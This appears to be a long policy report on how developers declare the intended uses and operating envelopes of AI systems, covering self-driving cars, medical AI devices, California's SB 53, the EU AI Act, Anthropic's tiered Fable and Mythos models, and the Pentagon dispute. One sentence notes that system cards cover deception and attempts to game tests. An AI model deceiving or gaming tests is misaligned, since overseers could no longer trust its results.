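| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and general restrictions | The public | No one before release; the Attorney General can act later |
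| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Intended tasks, suitable types of system, acceptable use policy | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request | The European Commission's AI Office, if it chooses to |
| The FDA's sample model card | Intended use, users, patients and limits of a device | Doctors and other users | FDA reviewers, as part of the application |
| US health-record software rules | Intended use, patients, users and out-of-scope uses | Clinicians | Certifiers check that the software can display the fields |

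SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report on its website. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no equivalent rule for intended uses, so a developer could probably comply by listing its model's intended uses as "coding, research and writing".

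The report only has to include "generally applicable" restrictions, so a limit that a developer negotiates with a single customer can stay private. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, from which they may redact trade secrets and security details, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The act does not cover most of the models on Hugging Face. The legislature accepted in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies might need further legislation.

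The EU relies less on publication. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, contrasts California's public reports with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators. Under Article 53 of the act, developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation for the authorities and give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

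A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers meet their duties and includes a documentation form. On the form, a developer may describe either the intended uses or the restricted and prohibited ones. A developer that lists only prohibited uses has declared the model fit for every other use, and no set of tests could support that claim. An authority that receives such a form should ask which uses the developer has evaluated.

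*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that signatories of the code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The code may not have caused the difference, because companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign. The average score for all 13 companies was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the questions and the list of companies had also changed. How people use the models was among the topics companies disclosed least about, so outsiders usually cannot compare what a developer declares with actual use.

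The FDA's sample card comes closest to a declaration that someone checks. It appears in the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, and makers do not have to use the format. If a maker uses it, FDA reviewers can compare the card with the clinical evidence in the same application. But the card describes a medical device, so it helps little with a general chatbot that some patients consult.

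The rules for health-record software have the most detailed list. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies predictive models has had to let clinicians see 31 "source attributes" for each model. Certifiers do not test whether the attributes are accurate. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules. Before dropping the fields, a vendor should check whether a final rule has removed the requirement. A hospital can require the same information by contract either way.

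### Why the boundary is hard to draw

The developer of the campus shuttle could divide six attributes into levels and count 4,096 combinations, but nobody can write such a list for requests in ordinary language. A request to summarise a contract can vary in length, language, legal system, the reader's knowledge and how the reader will use the summary, and a developer could add attributes indefinitely. Drawing random strings of words would not help, because nearly all of them are nonsense.

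The developer can instead sample what people actually ask. Suppose it sorts $N$ requests into kinds, and $N_1$ of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after two wartime codebreakers, gives the share of future requests that will be of a kind missing from the sample:

$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

If a developer examines a million requests and finds 20,000 kinds that occur only once, about 2% of future requests will be of a kind it has never examined. For a model that receives 100 million requests a day, that is two million daily. Sorting requests into narrower kinds would raise the figure. The estimate assumes that future users resemble past ones, and one large new customer, such as a chain of law firms, could make it wrong within a week.

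Developers also keep learning what a model can do after they release it. They test it with the prompts and tools they have thought of, and customers then connect it to other tools or run many copies together. Some users of the toxicity program discovered its problem with words such as "gay" after its launch. Unexpected strengths can appear the same way. If a developer does not know that its model can find flaws in industrial software, it has no reason to list attacks on factories as an excluded use.

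The customer's freedom to choose the use also makes it hard to tell whether a request falls within the declared limits, because those limits may depend on the user's purpose, which the text of the request may not reveal. For example, the owner of a website and a thief can both ask for a list of the weaknesses in its code. A declaration for an automated vehicle rarely has this difficulty, because conditions such as rain do not depend on the passenger's intentions.

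### Declaring the envelope for a product, a customer or a tier

These difficulties are a good argument against certifying a general-purpose model for everything it can do, but a weaker argument against certifying a product that contains such a model. The company that builds the product can restrict the inputs, users and outputs, then declare an operating envelope in the usual way. DeepHealth did this with its chest X-ray program.

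The product's maker still depends on the model's developer. If the developer replaces the model, the product's declared envelope stays the same, but its test results may no longer hold. The maker should fix the model version by contract and repeat the tests before accepting a new one. It also needs to know what the developer tested, which is the purpose of the documentation that the EU requires developers to give companies building on their models.

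A developer can also set different limits for each customer. A hospital with trained staff, records of every request and a person responsible for errors can use a model safely in ways that an anonymous user cannot. Aircraft operating limits similarly assume a qualified pilot. Negotiating with each customer is slow, so developers of the most capable models have started sorting customers into tiers.

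### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but security teams and life scientists must apply for the capabilities that Fable's safeguards restrict. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with version 5, when it offered Mythos to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

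Anthropic sets Fable's limits partly through software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, filters flag many queries about cybersecurity and biology, and a less capable model answers them. For most applications, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity queries and Claude Opus 5 the biology ones. Customers who connect their own software to the model have to configure this fallback themselves. A company that tested its product only on Fable 5.2 therefore has no evidence about the answers its users will receive from the fallback models, and should test those models too.

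The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted fields. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's published comparison includes only Mythos's results for the cybersecurity tests, so it does not show how much hacking ability the safeguards remove.

A simple calculation explains why the same request can be inside one tier's envelope and outside another's. Let $p$ be the chance that a request of a certain kind comes from an attacker, $H$ the harm if the model answers an attacker, and $B$ the benefit of answering anyone else. Answering does more good than harm if

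$$p\,H < (1-p)\,B, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{B}{H} \text{ approximately, when } p \text{ is small.}$$

Suppose the harm is 5,000 times the benefit, so the limit on $p$ is 1 in 5,000. If attackers send 1 in 1,000 of these requests in the public tier and 1 in 100,000 in the tier for verified security teams, the developer should refuse the public and answer the teams. But if attackers took over enough verified accounts to send 1 in 1,000 of that tier's requests, answering them would do more harm than good. An assessor of such an envelope has to examine the identity checks and account security as closely as the model.

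In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would continue to block some benign or borderline uses because it had chosen a wider safety margin. That is a sensible choice when letting a harmful request through could help someone attack a power grid, but it means that some researchers get weaker answers to harmless questions. The verification programmes reduce this problem for people who can prove who they are and why they need access, which is easier for a large company than for an independent researcher.

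Anthropic can change a model's operating envelope without changing the model. After launching Fable 5, it updated the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that users could get answers the filters had blocked. It is unclear whether an update like this counts as a "substantially modified version" under SB 53. If it does not, a developer can change the operating envelope without publishing a new transparency report. A stricter rule would require a new report whenever a developer changes the safeguards in a field it has identified as dangerous.

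The developer also decides when a tier is safe to open. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports, Anthropic first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, then released a public version less than three months later. Better filters may justify the change, but SB 53 did not require any authority to confirm that they did.

### The product page, system card and usage policy

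A customer who wants to know what Fable 5.2 is for has to combine several documents.

| Document | What it contains | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | Six groups of use cases, from coding to 3D design | Describes suitable uses; forbids nothing |
| System card | Safety tests and safeguards | Informs customers but does not bind them |
| Usage policy | Prohibited uses, and conditions for some high-stakes ones | Binds them by contract |
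| Verification programmes | Conditions for adjusted safeguards | Determine what the model will do for them |

Unlike the card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, a system card runs to many pages, covers the safeguards as well as the model, and concentrates on severe hazards. Reviewing earlier cards, Mamirov and colleagues found detailed material on biological risks, cybersecurity and deception in the card for OpenAI's GPT-5, and on agents and attempts to game tests in the card for Claude 4.5. This material is valuable to a government worried about weapons, but a hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters would probably learn little from it about how often the letters would contain errors.

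The usage policy comes closer to an indications statement. In the version that took effect in September 2025, Anthropic bans uses such as developing weapons. It also requires customers whose products give consumers advice in fields such as law and medicine to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that they use AI. These requirements are clear enough for an auditor to check at the customer's office, but Anthropic cannot tell from a draft letter whether a lawyer read it before it went out.

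By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It is preparing a system that would run this monitoring on data stored by the customer. Until that system is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention. This better protects their privacy but makes Anthropic less likely to notice misuse that is visible only across multiple requests.

### The dispute with the US defence department

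A contractual limit works only if the customer accepts it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances that the department would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the department's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

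Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance have different bases. The weapons limit can be a claim about fitness, like an operational design domain (ODD). If a model misidentifies targets too often, its developer is right to declare it unfit to select them without a human, and better test results could then justify lifting the limit. A model may be fully capable of mass surveillance, so that limit rests on a judgement about what the company is willing to help with, and technical evidence cannot settle a disagreement about that judgement.

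There is a reasonable case for the department's position. Elected governments and courts decide what a military may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision for itself. A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working during an operation even if the supplier interprets a clause differently. The case for Anthropic is that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does, and that companies may ordinarily decline to sell for a particular purpose. The department could have bought another model. Designating the company a risk went further, because it also restricted what other contractors could use.

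Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in the continued integration of Claude into its systems. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

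Both cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier. Neither settled whether a developer may restrict how a military uses its model. Other developers can therefore still write such limits into their contracts, but they risk losing the military and its contractors as customers. The parties should agree on the limits before the customer builds the model into its systems. The contract should also state who decides unclear cases and how much notice the developer must give before withdrawing access.

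## Recognising declarations drawn too narrowly or too vaguely

Developers define their own operating envelopes, and many can benefit from making them too narrow or too vague. A developer may declare fewer uses than it expects customers to make of the system, or describe the scope so loosely that nothing falls clearly outside it. An assessor who knows what the developer stands to gain has a better idea of where to look for these faults.

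### What developers gain

A narrow declaration can keep a product out of a costly legal category. An office assistant whose declared uses exclude ranking job applicants avoids the EU's high-risk duties, and a car sold as driver assistance needs no automated-vehicle permit in California. Narrowing the declaration also removes hard tests, because EU authorities skip listed scenarios outside a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

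Drawing a declaration too narrowly also shifts blame to the customer. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports that some providers of general-purpose AI forbid high-risk uses in their licence terms. If an employee screens CVs with the product anyway, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The employer then risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

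A broadly worded declaration forbids less, which may help a provider win contracts. According to CEE Legal Matters, some customers already study acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences. Vague wording is also hard to prove false, since nobody can say when a vehicle has failed in "other conditions". It leaves room for later changes too, because a maker that has declared "urban roads" can add a district without amending the declaration.

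In driving, makers have a reason to declare a narrow ODD wherever an authority examines all of it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, told the regulator NHTSA that makers already have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate. This argument is good in the EU, where the maker must convince an authority that the vehicle is safe in every declared condition, but weaker under US federal rules, which require neither an ODD nor a test of automated driving. It also explains only why a maker would keep an ODD small, not why the maker would keep it accurate.

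Makers of medical AI tend to declare a narrow purpose but describe the intended patients vaguely. A narrow purpose keeps the product similar to an older device, or outside device law altogether. Including a wide range of patients adds little work, because 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out.

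Developers of general-purpose models usually declare broad envelopes because customers pay for versatility. They exclude uses that carry legal duties or severe risks and often leave the rest open, as the sparse out-of-scope entries in model cards suggest.

### Honest reasons for a narrow envelope

A small envelope is often sound engineering. A developer who starts on quiet streets in dry daylight limits the harm from unforeseen faults and gathers data for the next step. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company judges readiness separately for each ODD, after analysing the risks specific to it. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a review of research on rapid development of automated vehicles, describes continuous loops of monitoring and software changes that help developers expand the ODD.

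If a developer releases a system in stages, its envelope should grow with the evidence. Waymo's has grown, but in medicine such growth is rare, at least for children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices. Of the 372 companies behind them, only seven had applied to extend a device to children after first labelling it for adults or without specifying an age.

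This doesn't prove that the others used staged release as an excuse. Data on children are scarce, partly because doctors avoid giving them unnecessary X-rays, and some of the devices would be useless for children anyway. But US doctors may lawfully use an adult device on a child, so a maker can earn some paediatric revenue without doing the paediatric study.

### A model of under-declaration

Suppose a maker that declares every use it expects earns 100 and spends 30 on compliance, which leaves 70. If it declares only a narrow use, it avoids the compliance cost and still earns 80, because customers use the product more widely anyway. Under-declaring therefore gains it 10. If the authority detects this with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $P$, full declaration pays better when

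$$80 - qP < 100 - 30, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{10}{q}.$$

With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 50. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Gain from under-declaring | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| Detection falls to 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Detection rises to 50% | 10 | 20 |
| Compliance costs 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Compliance costs 20 | 0 | No penalty needed |
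| Full declaration earns 110 | 0 | No penalty needed |
| Narrow declaration earns 90 | 20 | 100 |
| Narrow declaration earns 60 | −10 | No penalty needed |

The gain from declaring a system outside a regulated category is a small difference between large numbers, so raising the compliance cost by a third doubles the penalty needed to deter it. A legislator who adds duties to a category should therefore expect more makers to describe their products as falling outside it. The same applies to proposals for stricter medical testing. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that comparison with older devices is incompatible with machine learning and considers regulating medical AI as drugs or through a new centre. Stricter testing would discourage makers from claiming that their systems work for patients they had not studied, but it would also give makers more reason to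 label their systems as wellness products.

The most useful number for an assessor is the revenue from a narrow declaration, which is 80 only because customers ignore the limit. If the developer's software blocked undeclared uses, revenue might fall to 60, and the developer would do better to declare those uses and pay for compliance. A developer should be willing to enforce a narrow envelope if its reasons for it are honest, but will resist if it depends on undeclared use.

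The longer a maker gains before it can be caught, the larger the penalty must be. If the maker gains 10 a year for four years and faces a single 20% chance of detection at the end, the penalty must exceed 200. A regulator will sometimes punish an honest maker by mistake, and very high penalties make those mistakes more harmful. Better detection reduces that harm by allowing lower penalties.

Lawsuits from customers add to the expected penalty, though perhaps by less than a maker's lawyers fear. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers, finding no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware. Buyers are less likely to sue if they have to do so individually.

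### Why readers should distrust silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory of what sellers reveal voluntarily. Both theories imply that buyers should assume any information a seller withholds is unfavourable.

Suppose five makers sell similar systems that work in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the conditions a buyer will meet. Each maker knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie about it. If all five stay silent, a buyer expects the average, 60%, so the makers at 80% and 100% gain by publishing. The buyer then expects 40% from the silent makers, so the maker at 60% publishes too. That lowers the expectation to 30%, so the maker at 40% publishes. Only the maker at 20% is still silent, and the buyer can work out its figure from that.

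People often fail to reason this way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, could disclose private information to another, the receiver, or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

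If buyers in the example kept expecting 60% from every maker that published nothing, the makers at 20% and 40% would never publish. The buyer of the worst system would overestimate it by 40 percentage points.

Buyers of certified AI seldom get the feedback that made players more sceptical. A hospital, for example, may never learn that a program missed a tumour. Vague scope statements make the problem worse because they look like disclosure. A label that says "patients of all ages" can hide the same lack of data on children as a label that doesn't mention age. If the maker has left out a detail it could easily have given, such as the ages of the patients in its study, a reader should assume the detail is unfavourable until the maker provides it.

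That assumption has to be open to correction, because disclosure can create legal risk for developers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that broad US rules on evidence in civil cases could turn detailed safety documents into a legal burden for the companies that wrote them. Developers may also have no model to follow. An interview in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes the operational design domain (ODD) as a new concept without established best practice, and says nobody is sure how detailed a definition must be. An authority can address both problems by specifying the detail it wants and accepting sensitive evidence in confidence.

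### Voluntary safety reports

Since 2017, NHTSA has invited US automated-vehicle companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments covering 12 topics, including the operational design domain (ODD). NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) counted 59 companies that might publish one. Only 27 ever had, including two that offered just a web page and four whose links no longer worked. NHTSA knew of none that had updated its full report, although two had added an appendix.

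Cost explains little of this. NHTSA estimates that a report takes 600 hours, 25 of them on the ODD, and costs $70,596, a small sum for a company that can afford to put driverless cars on the road. A likelier reason is that companies face few consequences for saying nothing. NHTSA does not evaluate the reports, and its index of published reports, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, carries a notice that a listing is not federal approval.

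The reports vary greatly in content. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, found in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that many "lack meaningful safety or technical information". FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* quotes an NTSB investigator who called some reports detailed and technical and others "marketing brochures". However, Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* found that reports had generally become fuller over time and that BMW's was among the most thorough.

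The NTSB wants NHTSA to require the reports before testing and to evaluate them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked that companies also describe how they will publish data on crashes and how much their vehicles drive. Outsiders could then check the safety claims. In 2025 NHTSA renewed the scheme unchanged, saying that revising its guidance was outside the scope of the renewal.

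### What device labels leave out

Medical labels are compulsory but can be just as uninformative. Zapotoczny and colleagues found indications for use for 948 AI devices and sorted them by the age information they contained.

| Age in the indications | Devices |
|---|---|
| None | 565 |
| A broad description, such as "adult patients" or "all ages" | 224 |
| One limit in numbers, such as "18 years and older" | 134 |
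| Both limits in numbers | 22 |
| A narrow description, such as "newborns" | 3 |

The labels of 102 devices covered all ages, or adults and children generally. None of these devices listed a registered clinical trial, so a paediatrician could not check a trial record to see whether the maker had tested the device on children. Only 42 devices had a label specifically covering patients under 18.

Vague labels also went with quicker decisions. The FDA took a median of 107 days to review the all-ages devices and 162 days to review those with specific paediatric ages. The difference may come from the type of product, since 91% of the all-ages devices were for radiology, compared with 43% of the paediatric ones. If the labels caused the whole difference, a maker could save almost eight weeks by being less precise.

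A maker that leaves patient age out of its declaration is not necessarily hiding something. US rules on device labelling do not give instructions on age, and age may hardly matter for some image-processing software. The omission is serious when the software interprets anatomy that changes as a child grows.

### Checks for an assessor

The assessor should collect everything a customer sees, including the marketing, pricing and interface, and ask what use it suggests. Tesla told California's regulator that its system was driver assistance, yet its website described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

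The advertising began in May 2021. In December 2025, the California DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot", although an administrative judge had proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). This removed the misleading name without closing a business, but a maker that expects to avoid punishment by correcting its wording when caught has little reason to correct it earlier.

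In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the advertising of 119 medical devices with their FDA clearance summaries. They classed 15 (12.6%) as discrepant because the makers advertised AI or related techniques that the summaries did not mention. Another eight had suggestive marketing, with words such as "smart". These figures measure claims about technology, so they do not show how many makers advertised an undeclared medical use.

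The summary for NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system, describes it as an aid for measuring and displaying blood flow in the brain and detecting clots or other particles in the blood. But the advertisement described using the data to identify brain diseases. An assessor should ask whether the evidence covers identifying a disease as well as taking the measurement.

Assessors should also check prices and contracts against the declaration. If a company charges for an office assistant by the number of job vacancies filled, it expects customers to use the assistant for recruitment. CEE Legal Matters raises the case of a provider that bans CV screening but makes exceptions for a few valuable clients. The public terms would not show those exceptions, so the assessor should ask for the largest customers' contracts.

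HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) proposes that developers define a "target operating domain" alongside the operational design domain (ODD), including the specific routes or areas where the vehicle will work. The assessor can then compare the ODD, the target operating domain and the logs of actual journeys. A random sample of journeys is enough to find a large mismatch. If 30 of 200 sampled journeys fall outside the declaration, the true share is probably between 10% and 21%.

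Comparing a declaration with actual use requires records of that use. After investigating crashes in Williston, Florida, and Mountain View, California, the NTSB recommended that federal agencies define and require the data needed to understand how automated systems were operating. Without such data, an assessor may know that a car crashed on an unsuitable road but not how often other customers use the system there.

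For a medical device, the assessor should compare the patients covered by the indications with those in the study. Public documents often lack the information needed to do this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported demographics of the study population for 95.5% of devices and no reported assessment of bias for 91.3%. Reporting has improved, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave race or ethnicity.

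In radiology, the largest specialty, Lunde linked only three of 1,059 devices to a registered prospective trial. An assessor with access to the FDA's confidential files should check them before concluding that a maker tested nobody. A hospital without access should ask the maker and treat a refusal the same way as silence.

A declaration can be too vague because it leaves a term such as "paediatric" undefined. The FDA's device centre counts everyone under 22 as paediatric, while its drug centre stops at 16. Hospitals commonly move patients to adult care at 18. A 19-year-old could therefore be a child or an adult depending on who reads the label. The assessor should underline each such term and ask two people to apply it to the same borderline patient. The makers of a few devices gave a minimum weight or height instead, which a nurse can measure.

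An ODD can cover most of a road network and still be of little use if it has many gaps. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Hiller and colleagues, 2023) discusses how to measure ODDs. One simple measure is the share of trips that stay entirely inside the ODD. If each kilometre has a 95% chance of being inside, independently of the others, a 30 km trip has a $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%, chance of never leaving it. In practice gaps cluster, so more trips would stay inside, but an assessor should still ask for the share of whole trips inside the ODD as well as the share of kilometres.

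China approved a Changan car to drive itself on congested roads in Chongqing, and the driver has to take over each time the traffic clears. Such limits suit a first approval, but a buyer who heard only that the car drives itself would expect far more.

An exclusion deserves most suspicion when it removes conditions that are both common and difficult. Waymo's exclusion of widespread snow and ice in California rules out little in San Francisco, where snow hardly ever settles, but the same exclusion would rule out much of the winter in Minneapolis. WeRide's limits in California, which allow driving only in daytime and in little more than light rain, exclude conditions that any city has regularly. Those limits are reasonable for a test permit. If a company kept them for years in a commercial service, the assessor should ask whether it was still working on driving at night and who carried the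 passengers after dark.

### Remedies and their costs

A shared vocabulary is the easiest remedy for vague declarations, though it does nothing about one that is precise but too narrow. ASAM requires the attributes in its machine-readable format to be measurable and verifiable, so a term such as "other conditions" would stand out at once. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sees no clear benefit in demanding more detail than ISO 34503 already does. That is reasonable where a rule makes the standard compulsory, but a maker can ignore a voluntary one. For medical devices, the FDA could add fields for the lowest and highest age tested, and require the entry "not tested in children" where it applies. A column on VoxEU similarly advises policymakers to help customers understand what a maker's silence means.

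An authority could address narrowness by setting a minimum scope, for instance by refusing to license a robotaxi service that excludes night or rain. But this would also forbid the careful first stage that honest developers need, and might push a developer to declare conditions its vehicle cannot handle. In medicine, the data for a wider scope may take many years to collect. Zapotoczny and colleagues cite a research programme that assembled more than 20,000 chest X-rays of newborns, spanning 16 years, for one imaging model. A deadline would do less damage. The authority could accept a narrow declaration for two years, then require the developer to widen it, justify it with evidence or block undeclared use.

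Duties that cover foreseeable misuse reduce the reward for narrowing a declaration. If such duties add 15 to the maker's costs even under a narrow declaration, its profit in the model falls from 80 to 65, and full declaration becomes the better choice without any penalty. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the UN rules use the words "reasonably foreseeable" without guidance on how many scenarios are enough, which creates an effectively infinite test space.

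The objection is sound, but an authority could use logs to limit the testing it requires. It could require tests for any undeclared use that makes up more than 1% of sessions, and for rarer uses that could kill someone. Where software can recognise an undeclared use, blocking it is cheaper than testing it. The NTSB has recommended that carmakers stop driver-assistance systems from working in conditions they were not designed for.

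Publishing the share of use that falls outside the declaration would make poorly drawn declarations easier to detect and give buyers feedback they lack. But companies would have to keep records, which costs money and can intrude on privacy, and a developer can easily lower the share by widening the declaration or by not looking closely. Suppose a developer classifies 1,000 sessions and finds 750 inside the envelope, 50 outside and 200 unclear. The true share outside could be from 5% to 25%, so the developer should have to publish the unclear share too.

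Driving systems are the best place to start, because a vehicle's position and speed are easy to compare with its operational design domain (ODD). For a chatbot, it may be unclear whether so much of the use falls inside the declared envelope that the figure means little. Even when a high figure is reliable, the authority should ask for tests of the use outside the envelope before it considers a penalty, because the figure doesn't prove misconduct. In medicine, for example, off-label prescribing can be good medical practice when no authorised product exists.

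## What happens when a system is used outside its declared envelope

When a system fails, an enforcer first has to find out whether conditions were inside the declared envelope. If they were, the failure counts against the developer's claim that the system could handle them. If they were not, the enforcer has to find out who, if anyone, took the system outside the envelope. It may have been the user, the operator or the maker, or conditions may have changed on their own, as when fog forms around a moving car.

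| Finding | Who answers for it first |
|---|---|
| Conditions were inside the envelope | The maker, for a defect or an unjustified declaration |
| Conditions changed during use and the system carried on | The maker, for inadequate monitoring |
| The operator set the system up for an undeclared use | The operator |
| The maker's advertising or design invited the use | The maker |
| The user ignored a clear limit | The user, and perhaps the maker as well |

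The hardest disputes arise when users ignore a clear limit, because makers can foresee that some will, and software can often stop them. US law deliberately leaves doctors free to ignore a device's label. A Florida jury divided the blame between a Tesla driver and Tesla. Under the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's legal duties.

### What the records have to show

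An investigator needs the declaration in force on the day of the event, the software version, the state of the system in the period before the event, and a reading of the conditions from a source other than the system.

Crash records need to cover the seconds before impact, because a driving system can shut down before the car hits anything. In October 2021, a test car run by the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), rounding errors had made the software infer that the car's position was wrong and shut itself down, and the crash followed within 2.5 seconds. A log of the impact alone would have shown the driving system switched off. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports covers any system that was active in the 30 seconds before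 a crash. Reports under the order also cover whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), but the order has let companies withhold this information from the public as confidential business information.

California also requires a recorder, which the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a device that stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers just over half a mile in that time. If it entered a closed lane a mile before hitting a lorry, the required recording would begin after the mistake. This rule would not require any recording if the car drove through the closure without hitting anything.

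Since April 2026, companies have also had to report every "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Before that, the DMV learned of these stops only from social media and the news. Each report gives the speed limit, the length of the stop, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. The Assembly's list of what the report contains doesn't include whether conditions were inside the ODD, so an official would have to work that out from weather records and road notices.

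Inside Global Tech reports that since 1 July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The notice gives the time and place and confirms that the driving system was engaged, which is enough to check the vehicle's position against its declared map. The DMV can also order a company to supply information about "unpermitted operations".

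Incident reports show that use outside the envelope occurs, but not how dangerous it is. If a share $a$ of crashes and a share $m$ of all miles are outside the envelope, the crash rate outside relative to the rate inside is

$$\frac{a/m}{(1-a)/(1-m)}.$$

Suppose 30% of a driving system's crashes happen outside its declared envelope. If 10% of its miles are driven outside the envelope, the crash rate there is almost four times the rate inside. If 40% of its miles are driven outside, the crash rate there is about a third lower than the rate inside. An authority therefore needs the miles driven inside and outside the envelope as well as the crashes, and it cannot compare the two rates if a company reports only total mileage.

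Medical incident reports give less detail. US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to which their product may have contributed, including through user error. The form has a field for the patient's age, which an official can compare with the label. Officials can check limits that depend on the patient's history only if the person reporting mentions the relevant history. The glaucoma report on retinopathy software, mentioned earlier, suggests that someone may have expected such a test to cover a disease outside its indications, but it doesn't show how many others expected the same.

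### Why doctors may go off label

A US doctor may use a lawfully sold device for any condition in any patient under the doctor's care. Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1997, prevents the FDA from using the act to interfere with that choice but preserves the ban on makers promoting unapproved uses. For example, a radiologist may run a fracture-detection program intended for adults on a child's X-ray, but the maker's sales staff may not suggest that use.

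Doctors may use products off-label because the states, not the FDA, regulate medical practice, and because labels lag behind medical knowledge. A rare disease may never have an authorised product, since sales would not pay for the trial. The ban on promoting off-label uses protects the incentive to run trials. Without it, a maker could obtain clearance for a use that is easy to prove and then advertise a harder one it had never studied.

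The ban has exceptions. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman, Alfred Caronia, because prosecutors had based their case on his speech about off-label uses. In January 2025 the FDA published final guidance on how firms may send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses. A maker of an AI device can therefore send a paediatrician a scientifically sound study of the device in children, within limits, even if the label covers only adults.

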